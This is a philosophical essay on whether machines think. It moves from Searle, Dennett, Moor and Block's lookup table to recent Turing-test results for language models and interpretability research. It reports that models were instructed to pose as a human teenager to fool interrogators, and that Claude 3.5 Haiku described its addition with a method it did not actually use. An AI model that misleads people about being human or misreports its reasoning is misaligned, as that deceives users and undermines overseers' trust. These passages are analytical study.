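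A simple thermostat doesn't run a program, so this argument doesn't apply to it directly. Searle's answer to people who wanted to put the program in a robot with cameras and limbs is more relevant. He said the robot's connections to the world couldn't give its symbols meaning unless some mind already represented those connections. If he is right, a thermostat's connection to a room's temperature can't give it a belief about that temperature.

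Dennett rejected Searle's view that no number of connections can make a state meaningful, but he thought McCarthy's description credited the thermostat with too much. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if we attached it to different equipment, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. Dennett imagined improving it bit by bit, giving it eyes that notice shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Eventually it would fit no other job, and Dennett would say that it had beliefs about heat and about that particular room, because its states would have enough connections of the right kind.

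An ordinary thermostat has little claim to thought under Moor's criteria. It shows almost none of the varied behavior he counted as evidence, and it selects between on and off without working out or weighing options. His reason for preferring a mental explanation also doesn't apply, because "the switch closed when the room cooled" is as easy to understand as "it believed the room was too cold".

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett suggests a more general way to tell when a mental explanation is worth having. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signals. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but the explanation that it wanted food does. We don't need a mental explanation for a thermostat's switching, because one simple mechanism covers every case. A machine that passed the Turing test would discuss poems, sums and curdled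 sauces. Moor could defend a mental explanation of its success by showing that thinking unites those replies in a way that its program does not.

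## What does knowing how a machine works inside do to the claim that it thinks?

A machine often stops looking intelligent once we know how it works. Alan Turing described this reaction in a 1948 report. He imagined a weak chess player facing either another weak player or someone who finds each move by following written rules, and thought the player might struggle to tell which. Playing the rule-follower, he wrote in a passage that Proudfoot quotes, gives "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something alive". But a person who had found out the rules would have "little temptation to imagine intelligence". In 1952 he said that once we can follow the causes and effects in the brain, we similarly regard its work as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

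This is a believable account of how people react, but it is a poor argument against machine thought. The 1952 remark is about brains, so if seeing the causes of a process showed that it wasn't thinking, a complete neuroscience would show that nobody thinks.

Proudfoot believes Turing was making a different point, that intelligence, somewhat like color, depends partly on how observers respond to a thing. On this reading, it matters who the observer is. Turing wanted an "average" interrogator, which Proudfoot takes to rule out AI experts, and he wanted the teacher of a learning machine to have no detailed knowledge of its workings. Moor can't exclude experts on these grounds, because he regarded thinking as a process inside the machine. Someone who finds out the machine's rules has therefore learned something relevant, and Moor has to say whether it counts against the claim that the machine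 thinks.

Richard Purtill thought that knowing how a computer works undermines the claim that it thinks, because its program explains everything it puts out. As Saygin and colleagues report, he held that nobody can explain the behavior of thinking beings in purely mechanical terms. He added that a contraption of levers and wheels could do the computer's job. Geoffrey Sampson replied in 1973 that computers are easier to explain because people design them with ways of inspecting what they do, and because human beings have far more internal states and possible inputs. On Sampson's view, this difference in difficulty gives no reason to think that human behavior has no mechanical explanation.

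If thinking is by definition something human beings do, as Sampson held, then finding out that people are mechanisms would show that some mechanisms think. It wouldn't show that people don't think, just as finding out what water is made of didn't show that there is no water. This removes Purtill's reason for saying that no computer could think, though it doesn't show that any computer does.

Moor's argument about levels supports the same conclusion, because a mechanical explanation and a mental one can both be true. Moor wrote in 1979 that the polynomial Samuel's checkers program uses to choose moves doesn't rule out that the program is deciding, because a human player could choose moves the same way, only more slowly. We can apply the same test to other mechanisms by imagining a person who used the machine's method and asking whether we would still say the person was thinking.

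### Evidence that can change the verdict

In 1976, Moor held that evidence from inside a computer might overturn a justified conclusion that it thinks, but that we can justify that conclusion without such evidence. According to Saygin and colleagues, he warned against confusing the claim that inner evidence could overturn the conclusion with the claim that it is necessary for reaching it, because only the second threatens the Turing test, and he thought no critic had shown it to be true.

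Moor gave practical reasons for looking inside anyway. A program that generally performs well may contain hidden bugs, and a machine may be unable to justify a decision when we need it to. But his distinction doesn't tell us which discoveries should change our minds. Discovering that the machine runs a program can't be enough, because we know that about every computer before the test begins.

ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, is a clear case in which looking inside a machine should change our minds about whether it thinks. It imitates a psychiatrist, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. The program searches for keywords and ranks "father" above "everybody", so if you type "My father is afraid of everybody", it may ask what else comes to mind when you think of your father. Once we know this, we can explain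 why the question sounded sympathetic without supposing that the program knows what a father is. We can also predict that a remark about Father Christmas would get the same kind of reply.

### A machine that looks up its replies

ELIZA rarely fools anyone who sets out to test it. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined a machine that no line of questioning could expose. In a test lasting an hour, people could type only a finite number of strings of sentences, so in principle a huge team could go through them all. The team records on tape every string that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

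When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types out that string's second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types out its fourth, and so on until the hour is up. McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that the machine would also need to store pauses to be convincing. Aunt Bertha would presumably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

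Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and recorded it. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but we learn nothing from them about his own ability at chess.

Block rejected Purtill's complaint that the programmer does all the work as a general principle, though this argument sounds like it. He thought a machine with general methods of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even if people had built those methods in. He also didn't require a machine to work as we do. He imagined Martians who behave like us but have quite different psychological mechanisms, and said it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He objected to the lookup machine because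 its processing is too elementary. It would be just as unintelligent if its tape had come into existence by a cosmic accident, without any programmers. Block admitted he couldn't say what richer kind of processing intelligence needs, but he thought he didn't have to, just as we can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better one.

Moor can agree with this verdict. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he later presented it as an advantage of the inductive interpretation that we can withdraw the claim that a machine thinks when we find the table inside. Proudfoot replies there that any interpretation has this advantage if it doesn't treat passing the test as a guarantee of intelligence.

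It is less obvious why Moor should withdraw the claim. He had told Stalker that a program needn't compete with a mental explanation, and a lookup program is still a program. His two senses of "decision" suggest an answer. The lookup machine makes decisions only in the narrow sense, like someone picking any card, because it never works out or weighs what it might say. If we explained a reply by saying that the machine had considered the question and settled on a modest answer, we could see from its program that this was false. The checkers program does compare its options. The test of imagining a person also separates the two cases. Someone who chose checkers moves with a polynomial would still be deciding, but Block points out that someone who knew only English and had memorized replies in Chinese wouldn't understand the conversation.

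McDermott thinks that people dismiss the table too quickly. If scientists had a computational model of a human mind, they could convert it into a table automatically, with no team of writers to think up the replies. McDermott regards the result as an optimized version of the original program, and says that we should credit it with whatever mental states we would credit to the original. This weakens the objection that the table must be repeating its writers' thoughts. But the conversion can remove the steps that made us call the program a thinker. If the checkers program's choices were all stored in advance, the machine that looked them up would no longer compare anything.

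The table would also be too large to build. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible strings. We could shrink the table by storing only one reply to each remark, so that only the interrogator's fifty sentences multiply the possibilities, but that still leaves 10⁷⁵⁰ strings, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

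Block needed only a logically possible machine, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and one possible exception refutes a definition. An inductive argument is harder to refute this way. If a real machine passes a long test, we can be confident without opening it that it isn't using a complete table. Block did suggest a more realistic threat, a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, which might do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and stops paying attention. Such a machine would do better on shorter tests.

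### Language models take the test

Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, tested three of them and a version of ELIZA with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online through Prolific. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human.

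Some of the models received only background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who uses slang, leaves off final periods, mostly replies in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. The percentages measure how often interrogators chose the machine over the person.

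| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona easily meets the stricter pass mark, which requires that interrogators do no better than guessing. They did worse, choosing the machine as the human in 185 of 254 games, far too many to be chance. ELIZA's low score shows that they could spot a weak program under the same conditions.

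But Moor trusted the test because it is severe and allows questions about almost anything, and these games made little use of either feature. The median game contained eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The persona made their job harder, since it answered in about four words and claimed to know little, which left them hardly anything to examine. Many interrogators judged by style, and some chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

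Jones and Bergen answer that the models can't have won by superficial tricks alone, because in every game the machine had to seem more human than a real person. That is a good reply if the question is whether the machine seemed human, but they conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and doesn't directly test intelligence. Moor needs the conversation to show a wide range of thinking, and a teenager's small talk shows only a little of it.

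These results don't show how the models would have done under longer questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and recognized bots 60 percent of the time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people picked out human group discussions from AI-generated ones 61 percent of the time, and the length of the discussion made no significant difference. But those participants judged discussions without asking questions, so the result doesn't show whether more time would help an interrogator. Jones and Bergen suggest trying longer games, expert interrogators and rewards for correct answers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science objects that no reported test has followed Turing's own specifications, but Moor's argument depends on how searching the questions are, not on whether the test follows those specifications.

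It is also unclear how much even a good performance should now count as evidence of thought. *RogueAI* (2026) notes that language models routinely pass casual versions of the test, yet few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence. It argues that fluent, appropriate text is no longer a rare sign of underlying cognition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thinking machine would pass half the time and an unthinking one 1 percent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the machine thinks by 0.5 ÷ 0.01, or 50. If an unthinking machine would instead pass 40 percent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.25.

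However, we can't work out the second figure just from the fact that many language models pass. We would also have to know that those models don't think, which is the point in dispute. Evidence about how they work inside could help.

### What researchers find inside a language model

Purtill's picture of a programmer whose instructions explain every output doesn't fit these machines well. Engineers write the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what a model will write. No engineer wrote down a rule for choosing its rhymes, so anyone who wants to know the rules has to investigate the finished model.

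In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied the inner workings of one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke its internal activity down into "features", patterns that tend to become active in connection with a recognizable word or idea, and traced how these features affect each other. They then strengthened or suppressed some features to see whether the output changed as expected.

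In one case, the researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found that features for "rabbit" were active before the model had written the first word of that line, although it produces text piece by piece and could have looked for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

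This supports a particular mental explanation, that the model had a word in mind and wrote toward it, over the rival explanation that it improvised until the last word. We would say a poet who worked like this was planning. The lookup machine might contain the same couplet, but it would have no state we could change to make it compose a new line with a different ending. The finding also shows why it is a mistake to dismiss a model because it "only predicts the next word", since predicting the next word is the task and planning ahead can be a way of doing it.

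This evidence is limited because the features come from a simplified stand-in for the model, and the researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Planning a rhyme is also a small part of what Moor meant by thinking.

The same researchers looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. It used two paths at once. One estimated the answer at around 92, while the other calculated the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply gave the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

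Here the evidence from inside the model refutes the model's own mental explanation of what it did, but does not show that no thinking took place. A person who estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately would still be doing arithmetic, though in an unusual way. People also give mistaken accounts of their own reasoning. Moor observed that people often choose food or clothes without being even slightly aware of why, which is how advertisers' "hidden persuaders" can work on them.

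The finding does matter for how we question a machine. Moor thought that when we can't easily classify a computer's decisions as right or wrong, we should look at the justifications it gives for them. His example was MYCIN, which used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections. It could explain its conclusions by citing the rules it had used, so its explanations were a guide to how it worked. The language model's account of its addition didn't describe how it had added the numbers, though it might still convince an interrogator because most people would give the same account. A justification can be good even if it doesn't describe how the machine reached its answer, but then we can't use it as evidence of what happened inside the machine.

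Even an accurate list of active features wouldn't show what a model believes or wants. In *Propositional Interpretability in AI*, also from 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to identify a system's propositional attitudes, which are attitudes toward a proposition, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. A feature for "rabbit" is at most a concept, and the model might be expecting the word, intending to write it or just associating it with carrots. To tell these apart, we have to find out what the feature does. In the couplet, it shaped the words leading up to the rhyme, as we would expect of an intention.

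Chalmers calls the larger goal "thought logging", which would mean recording all the relevant attitudes in an AI system as they change. He presents it as a challenge that existing methods don't yet meet. Moor's reply to Stalker lacked a way to say which of a machine's operations amount to which thoughts, and a reliable log would supply one. The log still wouldn't persuade someone who believes real thought also requires consciousness, or caring about the outcome.
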